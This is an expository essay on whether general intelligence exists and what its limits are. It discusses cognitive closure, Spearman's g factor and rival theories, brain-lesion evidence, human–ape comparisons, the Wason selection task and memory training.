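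That last step needs more support. Dogs can't understand quantum mechanics, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that dogs are below the threshold and people are above it. But Rees disputes that there is only one threshold, so it can't be taken for granted.

The hardware argument also doesn't show that being able to compute something means being able to understand it. Suppose a clerk spends a few million years working through a program that simulates an alien physicist. Universality guarantees that the clerk can write down the right symbols, but not that the clerk will know what they mean, since following the rules takes no insight. (The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.) Deutsch's device avoids this problem because it is connected to the brain, so its owner might understand the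 physics. That would show that a human brain can be part of something that understands alien physics, which someone could accept while still doubting that unaided people can understand it.

Patel asked Deutsch about the more than a fifth of American adults who performed at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. People at that level can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage. He said that so large a group must differ in software, by which he means what they have learned and how they think, and that some of them would have to learn much of a culture as well as the subject. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He also thinks an ape could have a fully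 human intellect if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons.

If rewiring the brain is allowed, an ape could also understand quantum computing. The claim that humans can in principle understand anything therefore sets them apart only if they can do so by ordinary learning. For most people, that is a prediction about what teaching can achieve, and the universality of computation is no evidence for it.

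Deutsch's claim is also hard to test. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes him telling the journalist John Horgan that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". If something did remain a mystery, one could always decide it wasn't worth understanding.

### Thoughts nobody can think

Several prominent thinkers believe in cognitive closure, the idea that the way the human mind works permanently shuts it off from some truths. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most general argument for it. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he held that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure, which limits what it can represent. There must therefore be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", and the same would be true of aliens and computers.

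But a finite structure can have an unlimited range. Place-value notation, for example, can express every whole number with ten digits and a few rules, though it can't express a melody. So Fodor may be right about minds, but he needs to show that our structure is the kind that leaves something out, not just that it is finite.

The linguist Noam Chomsky relied on biology instead. He divided unanswered questions into problems, which humans could solve in principle, and mysteries, which they never will. He regarded the ability to do science as a biological faculty, and thought it a truism that such a faculty has limits. A rat can learn a complicated maze but not one that requires a right turn at every prime number, however long it practises. Chomsky thought it would be strange if no question were beyond humans in the way the prime-number maze is beyond the rat. The mathematician Richard Hamming,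 whom Yampolskiy quotes, noted that dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people can't, and thought nobody should be surprised if evolution has also left us with "unthinkable thoughts".

These analogies make closure plausible, but they don't identify anything we are closed to. The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed some examples, including free will, the self and, above all, how a brain produces consciousness. He thought these things have natural explanations that another kind of mind might find easy.

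McGinn argued that human minds can't explain consciousness because of the way they understand things. People break a thing into parts and work out the laws by which the parts combine. This works well for kidneys, but he argued that one can list every neuron and connection in the brain and still have no idea why there is any experience at all. Philosophers have tried reducing the mind to matter, accepting it as a basic fact, treating it as magic and denying that it exists. McGinn thought that none of these had removed the puzzle, and he took our lasting bafflement as a sign of cognitive closure, meaning that the human mind is unable to grasp the solution.

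Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that people can have a true theory without finding it intuitive, or find a theory intuitive when it is false. Astronomers once had a good intuitive grasp of a false theory, in which the sun went round the earth. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions although, as Richard Feynman said, nobody understands it. If McGinn is baffled when he thinks about neurons and experience, that may mean that the true theory of consciousness will feel very odd, but it doesn't follow that nobody will find it.

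### Extended minds and their limits

Boudry and colleagues object more broadly that arguments for closure consider only a single brain with no help. Hamming's comparison with the senses rather supports them. People can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but they have built instruments that turn both into something they can see or hear. Similarly, writing has extended memory, and mathematics has extended what people can reason about. No mathematician can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, the way anyone can picture a cube, but mathematicians can routinely work out that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces.

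Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. The prediction seems sensible but turns out to be wrong. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but mathematics, instruments and above all the pooling of many people's efforts made the difference. People can combine these aids in endless ways and keep inventing new ones, so Boudry and colleagues think anyone who claims that something is permanently beyond human understanding has to show that no possible combination would help.

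People can also extend their intuition. Students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics and calculating everything, but experienced physicists can often tell that an answer is wrong before they have worked out why. Analogies help, and people can build one on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The solar system had itself once seemed a bizarre idea, and Newton had explained its orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

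This is a good answer to McGinn, who claimed to know that humans could never answer particular questions, but it is much less successful against the more modest view that *some* truths are beyond human understanding.

The history of science is a biased sample because, as LeCun pointed out, people can't imagine what lies outside their comprehension. The record would contain triumphs like relativity even if there were also a great deal that people could never grasp. The alien anthropologists who were wrong about space-time might have been right about something else that we still haven't noticed.

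People could build an ultraviolet camera because they already had the concept of light and could guess that there might be more of it than they could see. A dog with the same camera learns nothing about ultraviolet. If humans can't form some concept, they may not be able to design a notation for it or recognise an answer that uses it. Working together helps when a problem can be divided into parts that someone in the group can understand, but if everyone lacks the same concept, adding more people with the same limits may not supply it. People can build new concepts out of old ones, as the cannonball shows, and nobody knows how far this can go.

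Believers in closure also could never meet the demand to rule out every possible combination of aids, even if closure were true. An optimist would be equally unable to prove that some combination will work for every question. Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that people may never fully represent some areas of reality or fully comprehend some theories.

They expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each advance costing more than the one before but no point at which progress has to stop. On a limited budget, though, rising costs can still bring progress to an end. If every discovery cost twice as much as the last, a thousandfold increase in spending would buy only about ten more. Humanity might then leave most questions unanswered, even if it could in principle answer every question it met.

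### Who understands a very long proof?

According to Boudry and colleagues, probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. A mathematical proof is a clearer example, because it has definite parts and somebody can check each one.

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all other finite groups, a little like the prime numbers in multiplication. Mathematicians have proved that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. A graduate student can understand the statement of this theorem, but the original proof runs to more than ten thousand pages, in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, mostly published from the 1950s onwards.

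Probably no one has checked every line, but more because of the time it would take than because of any lack of ability. At two pages a day, a person could read ten thousand pages in less than fourteen years, so the proof easily passes Yampolskiy's 120-year test. By the last page, though, the reader might not remember the first few thousand clearly. The leading specialists knew the overall strategy, knew some large parts in detail, and relied on colleagues for the rest. This is a real kind of understanding, but it falls short of seeing for oneself that the whole proof is correct.

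Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. He had been misinformed about one large case, the "quasithin" groups, for which there was only an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that case, about 1,200 pages long, in 2004. For two decades, the experts each understood their own parts but did not have a complete proof between them, though many mathematicians used the theorem as if they did. To understand the theorem as a community, and not just as a pooled group, the members have to make sure that the parts fit together and that none is missing.

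If the last person who understands a section of the proof dies, nobody understands that section until someone learns it again, even though it is still in the library and the theorem is still true. This is one reason Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started to write a shorter and more unified proof, whose first volume came out in 1994.

People can also establish a result without anybody understanding why it is true. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and one person reading a character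 a second would need some six million years to read it. Eight billion people could divide it up and read it in about seven hours, but none of them would then be able to say what is special about 7,825.

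## What test batteries show in people and other animals

Psychologists study generality by giving the same people many different tests, called a battery, and looking at how the results are related. Spearman's measures included school subjects, and in 1904 he published the correlations between boys' results in these subjects at an English preparatory school. The subject called "English" covered every lesson taught in English, including history and geography. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

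| | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | | | 0.64 |

Boys who did well in French tended to do well in English, with a correlation of 0.67. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets of results have in common, which is about 45%. The other 55% came from whatever affected one subject and not the other, including luck on the day.

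### Extracting a general factor

To extract g from a table like this, we suppose that each boy has some level of g and that each subject depends partly on g and partly on things peculiar to that subject. The strength of a subject's link with g is its loading, $\lambda$. If nothing except g connects the subjects, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The three correlations between Classics, French and English then give

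$$\lambda_C\lambda_F = 0.83, \qquad \lambda_C\lambda_E = 0.78, \qquad \lambda_F\lambda_E = 0.67.$$

Multiplying the two equations that contain French and dividing by the other one leaves

$$\lambda_F^2 = \frac{0.83 \times 0.67}{0.78} \approx 0.71,$$

so g accounts for about 71% of the variation in French. The same steps give 63% for English and 97% for Classics.

Three subjects give only three correlations, and there are three loadings to adjust, so the perfect fit is not evidence for a single factor. Adding mathematics makes a test possible. Its correlation with Classics implies a loading of 0.71, which predicts correlations of 0.60 with French and 0.57 with English. The actual correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so a single factor fits the pattern roughly. Modern programs adjust all the loadings at once to fit the whole table as closely as possible.

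Spearman also tested how finely the boys could tell two musical notes apart, and this ability correlated 0.65 with their performance in French. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities all depend on one common function or group of functions. This part of his work included only 33 boys, and he wrote that the idea needed far more evidence.

Later batteries have repeatedly confirmed the correlations. g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The figure depends partly on the method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports 55% for the first principal component and 40% for a factor model, using the same four tests taken by thousands of British adults. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variation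 as possible, including some that belongs to a single test, while a factor model counts only variation that tests share. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found an average of about 46% outside the West, in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). Groups working together on a battery also produce a similar factor, which explains 43% of the variance on average, according to *g versus c*.

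### What differences between people leave out

The g factor doesn't show how good any of Spearman's boys were, or at how many things, because it is calculated from correlations, which compare each person only with the average. If a teacher took 30 marks off every boy's French paper, none of the correlations would change. Spearman's table could have come from a school of excellent linguists or from one where the best boy knew forty words of French, and the g factor would be the same in both.

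This method also mostly misses abilities that everyone has. Almost every child learns to speak a language, recognise hundreds of faces and guess what other people want. These abilities would be some of the best evidence that an individual human is generally intelligent, but they add little to the differences between people, and so to g.

Test makers discard questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong, since those don't distinguish between people. This leaves only tasks that some people can do and others can't, so Chollet's objection that intelligence tests contain only tasks humans can do fully applies here. No battery asks people to find north by the earth's magnetic field, as some birds can. If one did, everyone would fail and the test maker would drop the question. Finding g in 31 more countries makes it less likely that Western schooling produces the correlations, but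 the tests still contain only tasks that humans can do.

A pattern across people can also differ from the pattern within each person. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, looked for this difference in mental tests. They had 101 young adults do nine tasks of memory and speed on about a hundred days over six months, to see whether a person who did unusually well for them at one task on a given day also did unusually well at the others.

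On a measure of how evenly all nine tasks share a common factor, with a maximum of 3, differences between people scored 2.93. Daily fluctuations within each person scored 2.08, and only 1.06 once the researchers had removed gradual improvement from practice. The pattern of fluctuations also varied a good deal from person to person. These results rule out inferring the structure of each person's mind from the structure of differences between people. They don't rule out a general ability, because one that stayed the same from day to day could explain differences between people without showing up in daily fluctuations.

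Tracking growth over years is a better way to look for such an ability. One of the four studies in *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) tested children between the ages of 6 and 13 three times, a year apart. The correlations between the tests hardly changed, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. If g were a single process that drove development faster in some children, one might expect the same children to improve broadly in both years.

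### Why the scores correlate

The traditional explanation is that people differ in some general property of the mind or brain that affects their performance on every test. Genetic evidence fits this fairly well. In *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, a single genetic factor accounted for 46.8% of the genetic variance in 12 tests. But genes that affect several separate processes, each useful in many tests, would also produce a factor like this.

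The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that no common cause is necessary. Suppose that the mind has a large number $N$ of small processes, which vary independently from person to person and matter equally, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If French uses a share $p_F$ of the processes and English a share $p_E$, they will have about $N p_F p_E$ in common, and the correlation between them will be about

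$$\frac{N p_F p_E}{\sqrt{N p_F}\sqrt{N p_E}} = \sqrt{p_F\,p_E}.$$

With shares of 71% and 63%, this comes to 0.67, which is what Spearman found. These are the same percentages that the earlier calculation credited to g. Thomson's many little processes and Spearman's single factor can produce the same table, so we can't tell from the table which is right. On Thomson's account, tests that each measured only one process should not correlate with each other, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that such tests seem impossible to make.

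Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived this idea in 2016 as process overlap theory. In their version, the selection of processes isn't random. Each test needs some processes specific to its content, such as words or shapes, and some executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, which many different tests need. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for weakness in one verbal process with strength in another, but can't make up for a weak executive process in this way. A person with poor control of attention may therefore do badly on a vocabulary puzzle, a mental rotation and a sum, whatever their other strengths. No single process is needed for every test. On this theory, g summarises test results, as a price index summarises prices, and doesn't cause them.

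Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out more words from context. In the simplest case there are two abilities, which settle at levels $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1.$$

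Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the levels the two abilities would reach if neither affected the other, and $c$ is how much each point of one adds to the other. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are uncorrelated across people and vary equally, the final abilities still have a correlation of $2c/(1+c^2)$. With $c = 0.385$, the correlation is again 0.67.

The theories make different predictions about change, so researchers can test them by following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning over the next year and a half, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism accounted for these changes better than either a common cause or the theory that people invest their reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge. But the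 study measured only two abilities, tested people only twice, and didn't try improving one ability to see whether the other improved too.

A person who can do many kinds of task therefore does not necessarily have a single general ability. She might instead have a few widely useful processes, or abilities that helped one another develop. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that we can measure the breadth of an AI's performance without assuming a hidden trait called intelligence, and the same is true of people.

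### What brain damage shows

If a general system exists, damage to it should impair many abilities at once. The neuroscientist John Duncan has proposed that the multiple-demand network, a set of regions mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, is such a system. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* describes brain scans in which these regions are active during tests of working memory, switching attention, stopping a response and many other things. Duncan links the network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when prior knowledge helps little. But a region can be active during a task without the task depending on it, so the stronger evidence comes from patients with brain damage.

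According to *Hebb and Cattell*, the psychologist Donald Hebb did an early test of four patients after surgeons had removed their left frontal lobes. He saw no apparent fall in IQ, though only one of them had taken the test before surgery. One possible reason is that many IQ tests measure learned knowledge, which often survives brain damage. Duncan and colleagues later found three patients with frontal damage who did much worse on a test of fluid intelligence than on a standard IQ test.

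The best evidence for his network comes from a 2010 study by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues. It covered 80 patients with damage in different parts of the brain. Patients who had lost more of the network had also lost more fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not predict any loss.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, came to a different conclusion from a larger sample. They gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which a person chooses the figure that completes a pattern. The healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not reliably different. Those with left frontal damage solved 7.7, and those with right frontal damage solved 6.5. Patients whose damage reached the multiple-demand network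 did not do significantly worse than those whose damage missed it.

This last result is weaker than it looks. Only 23 of the patients with scans had no damage to the network. The researchers measured the extent of the damage by the share of each patient's injury that lay inside the network, not by how much of the network the injury had destroyed. A tiny injury entirely inside the network would count as 100%, while a huge one that destroyed far more of it might count as 30%. The study is better evidence that the right frontal lobe matters than that the rest of Duncan's network doesn't.

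Some of the same researchers later tested 247 patients and implicated one right frontal network in drawing analogies, making deductions and solving Raven's problems (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*). But Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, extracted g from the scores of 473 patients on 23 tests and linked it mainly to the left side of the brain, around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and in the connections beneath. About half of these tests used words, including naming pictures, repeating sentences and remembering lists, which may be why g appeared near the language areas. Where general intelligence seems to be in the brain depends a good deal on which tests are used to measure it.

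Sozer and colleagues also mapped memory, language, speed and visual ability separately. After they removed the part of each that g accounted for, the maps overlapped less. So people appear to have specialised systems as well, and a general factor can make these look more alike than they are.

Test batteries hardly measure some important abilities. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage who did well on intelligence tests but could not organise a short list of errands. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, summarise later work with the same pattern. Loss of fluid intelligence predicts how badly patients do on several classic laboratory tests of planning and control, but not how badly they do on a more lifelike task.

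### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thinks that g is the wrong place to look for general intelligence. Someone studying how birds stay in the air would learn little from why some pigeons fly slightly faster than others, and more from comparing pigeons with animals that can't fly. Yudkowsky therefore compares humans with chimpanzees, which have similar DNA and brains about a third of the size.

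Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have no instinct for either, but they can learn to build both, as well as skyscrapers and space probes. They outperform chimpanzees at a vast number of apparently unrelated tasks, and evolution can't have prepared them for each one separately. Yudkowsky infers that human brains have some set of features that chimpanzee brains lack, which together let people learn many different domains. He doesn't assume that one part of the brain is responsible or that people are perfectly general, and he thinks their lead over chimpanzees is just as remarkable despite their obvious gaps.

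This avoids the main weakness of g, because it counts abilities that all humans share. It shows that there is a large difference to explain, but not that the difference lies in individuals, since no single person has ever built a space probe. If humans were only much better at learning from one another, each generation would start with the last one's solutions, and human culture could pull ahead in every domain even if individuals were not much better at solving new problems. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to give individuals of both species the same tasks.

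Esther Herrmann and colleagues did this in 2007 with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following a gaze, understanding a pointing gesture and copying a solution. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes 33–36%. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a tube with a reward inside. Children copied the method, but apes tended to try to break the tube or pull the contents out with their teeth.

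The children were not ahead on both kinds of task, as they should have been if humans were simply more intelligent all round. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for a specific human talent for social learning. However, all the experimenters were human, so only the children were watching and communicating with members of their own species.

The children's age is a more serious limit. Many of the apes were adolescents or adults, and a two-year-old can't do most of what makes people candidates for general intelligence. Equal scores at that age don't mean adult humans and adult chimpanzees would be equal. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues compared children aged two to four with young chimpanzees and bonobos. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four they were also ahead on physical tasks, while the apes had stayed at about the level they reached at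 two. Social ability may come first and help children learn the rest, or a more general ability may mature later. The age differences alone don't distinguish these explanations, because four-year-olds have had two more years of both growth and teaching.

Chimpanzees sometimes appear to outperform human adults. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. Ayumu succeeded about 80% of the time, and university students about 40%.

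Ayumu had practised far more than the students, however. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that two people matched his accuracy after practice, and trained students in a 2010 experiment by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson did better than he had. So people can learn to do the task as well as a chimpanzee, but the original result is still a reason not to assume that they will win every comparison without training.

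### General factors in other animals

Animals of the same species also differ from one another, so researchers can look for a g factor in them, as Spearman did in schoolboys. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five different learning tasks and found a factor that explained 38% of the variance, not far below the usual range for humans. Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams found a general factor in 68 border collies. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2016) and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates.

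They warn that more proof is needed before calling such a factor intelligence, particularly in primates. A mouse that is less afraid of the apparatus, or hungrier for the reward, may do better on every task without being better at learning. Results can also vary between samples. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues analysed the differences between their own chimpanzees and found one factor for spatial tasks and another for everything else, but no general factor. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave much the same battery to 99 other chimpanzees and found a general factor.

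If mice have a g factor, g can't be what lets humans do so many things that mice can't. It may reflect something that mice and humans share, such as attention, but even a mouse that outscores all other mice on every test will never learn to read. This further supports Yudkowsky's view that the human range of abilities is a separate question from g.

Comparing whole species addresses that question more directly. In 2006, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined many experiments on primates and found that some groups, above all the great apes, did better than others across quite different tasks. Humans are therefore not the only species that can be better than another at many things.

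Burkart and colleagues think the minds of humans and other vertebrates contain two kinds of specialised skill. Some develop automatically with fixed content, as instincts do. Animals learn others and practise them until they become automatic, as people do with reading. An adult's fast, specialised skill therefore does not prove that evolution designed the brain for that task, and many specialised skills may come from a general ability to learn. They favour an explanation in which growing up among skilled companions does much to develop that ability.

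### Darwin and the case for a difference in kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The general factors in mice and apes, and the equal scores of chimpanzees and small children on physical tasks, are roughly what he would have expected.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that animals can perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but think only humans can represent a relation separately from how things look and then reason about relations between relations. To see that a heart is to the body as a pump is to a fountain, a person has to ignore what hearts and pumps look like and compare what they do. They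 think analogy, language, causal explanation and understanding other minds all depend on this ability. If they are right, the lack of one ability could explain a gap between humans and other animals in many domains.

Much of the argument concerns a test in which an animal sees a card with two identical shapes, AA, and has to choose BB rather than CD. BB has no shape in common with the first card, so choosing it seems to require the idea of sameness. Chimpanzees have passed after learning to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by noticing only how varied each card is, since AA and BB have no variety and CD has some. On a standard measure of variety, two different shapes have 1 bit and 16 different shapes have $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so an animal that relies on variety should find large arrays much easier. Baboons and pigeons do perform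 worse as the number of shapes falls.

In a 2015 study by Anna Smirnova and colleagues, hooded crows also chose correctly between cards with only two shapes, after training only on matching identical things. This weakens the claim that animals need human symbols to pass. It doesn't fully answer Penn and colleagues, because the crows could still have chosen correctly by detecting variety when one card had no variety.

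Young humans have the same difficulty. Jean-Rémy Hochmann and colleagues found in 2017 that children of three and four fail the test when each card has two shapes, and that children don't pass reliably until about six. Three-year-olds succeeded only when they could rely on variety, as many animals do. Most people eventually gain the ability, so adult humans may still differ in kind from other animals. But children can talk, and do better than apes on social tasks, years before they pass the test. The capacity Penn and colleagues describe therefore either matures slowly or depends on something children learn. Learning is a plausible explanation, since a chimpanzee passes only after training with tokens.

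## Experiments on what individuals cannot do

Almost any adult can see that AA goes with BB. In the 1960s the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that looks only a little harder, but nearly everyone who tried it got it wrong. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose only the cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

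- D could break the rule, because the number on the back might not be 3.
- K can't break it, because the rule only covers cards with a D.
- 3 can't break it either. If there is a D on the back, the card fits the rule, and if there is any other letter, the rule doesn't apply.
- 7 could break it, because there might be a D on the back.

The answer is therefore D and 7. Only five of the first 128 students to try a puzzle of this form solved it, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Another 46% chose the equivalent of D and 3, and 33% chose D alone. Nautilus recounts that one person told Wason they felt very unhappy about their choice but would make it again. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the puzzle less than half the time in a study cited by *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022).

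### The same puzzle in a bar

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version of the task about under-age drinking. The students imagined they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card had a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the sides facing up were beer, Coke, 22 and 16. An officer needs to turn over the beer and 16 cards, which correspond to D and 7. Almost 75% of the students chose those two cards, according to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023).

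Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined the results of 228 experiments with different kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Experiments | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday facts, such as how somebody travels to a city | 44 | 29% |
| What people may or must do | 80 | 64% |

These percentages leave out people who chose unusual combinations of cards, so the true success rates were lower.

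A general ability to reason with "if" should work on problems about letters as well as problems about beer. The results suggest that many people solve the bar problem with a domain-specific ability, which works for some kinds of content but not others. Psychologists disagree about what this ability is.

Griggs and Cox thought that people do well when the puzzle reminds them of a case where somebody broke the rule, and students in Florida presumably knew many under-age drinkers. This would also explain some inconsistent results with everyday rules. In *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971), 10 of 16 London students solved the puzzle when the rule was about journeys to English cities, compared with 2 of 16 who got an abstract rule. Later experiments with students in Plymouth found a much smaller improvement or none. Griggs and Cox suggested that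 students so far from those cities were less likely to have made the journeys.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides tested this explanation with rules that nobody could remember anyone breaking, such as that a man eating cassava root must have a tattooed face. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) describes how some of her Harvard students read a story in which cassava root was a rationed treat that only tattooed men had earned. Others read that tattooed men lived in a different place, and that men perhaps ate whatever grew nearby. About three-quarters of those given the first version solved it, compared with about a quarter of those given the second, although both versions used the same strange rule.

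Cosmides concluded that people have evolved specialised procedures for reasoning about exchanges, including one that looks for cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". Logically, the cards to check are then the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava root. But a cheater is still a man who eats the root and has no tattoo, and most students chose the man eating it and the man with no tattoo. So the students who had solved the original version were probably looking for cheaters, and their choices happened to agree with logic.

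Some later evidence comes from R.M., a patient with damage to the front of the brain and to regions involved in emotion. Valerie Stone, Cosmides and colleagues reported in 2002 that R.M. got 70% of problems about safety precautions correct, about the same as healthy people, but only 39% of problems about social contracts. This is what one would expect if people have a separate system for detecting cheaters, though it is only one patient.

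Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, think that people hardly reason about the cards at all. While reading the puzzle, people form an intuition about which cases matter, and they pick the cards that fit it. If this is right, a writer should be able to make any rule easy by drawing attention to the cases that would break it. In one example, a journalist visits a small country whose prince boasts that everybody of working age there has a job. People of working age without a job would break this rule. They are a familiar category, the unemployed, and the prince is obviously denying that there are any. In this version, 70% of people chose the right cards, but only 25% did when the prince said instead that everyone over 65 is without a job.

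The prince's boast isn't a contract, and nobody in the story is cheating, so Cosmides's theory doesn't explain why this version is easy. Relevance also affects how people reason about rules that say what someone must do. Sperber and Girotto describe an experiment with a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% of people chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When it had been repealed, and the task was to see whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards. Cosmides and her colleagues reply that if two mental systems could handle a problem, the more specialised one should take over. Sperber and Girotto accept that people may have a system for detecting cheaters, but think this puzzle can't show whether they do.

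Neither side argues for a single general ability to reason, since Sperber and Girotto think the ability to understand what other people mean is also an evolved specialism. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a third explanation in 1985, that people learn a general pattern for permissions from experience. When they tested a permission rule with almost no content, that anyone who wants to take action A must first satisfy precondition P, 61% of people chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objects that the permission puzzle explained its rule in two ways, while the puzzle with letters and numbers explained its rule in only one.

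Learning can evidently produce a similar pattern without an evolved system for detecting cheaters. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* found that what a problem is about also affects AI systems that learn from text. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that these systems also tend to do better with social rules, though the advantage is smaller than it is for people. The puzzle is therefore good evidence that people's reasoning depends on content, but much weaker evidence that evolution built specialized parts of the mind for it.

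People can also learn the selection task. Wason and Shapiro found that letting students experience the puzzle's logical structure beforehand helped them little. But *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that people switch to looking for cards that could break the rule in a version where they make repeated choices and get feedback. People also do much better in groups.

### Seventy-nine digits and six letters

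Practice can greatly improve a person's ability at one task while changing very little else about them. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon published the best-known example in 1980. Faloon was also the subject, an undergraduate with an average memory for a college student. For about an hour a day, three to five days a week, he listened to random digits at one a second and tried to repeat them. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he didn't. At first he could repeat about seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, he could repeat 79.

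Faloon was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group didn't work as a time, he tried an age or a date, so 893 became 89.3, a very old man, and 1944 became near the end of the Second World War. He also learned to arrange the groups into larger groups so that he could recall them in the right order.

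Two months into his training, the researchers gave him lists that he couldn't turn into running times, and his performance fell almost to where it had started. After three months, he could repeat about six consonants. If practice had enlarged his short-term memory, he should have been able to repeat more. He seems instead to have learned to store digits in long-term memory, using knowledge that had nothing to do with letters.

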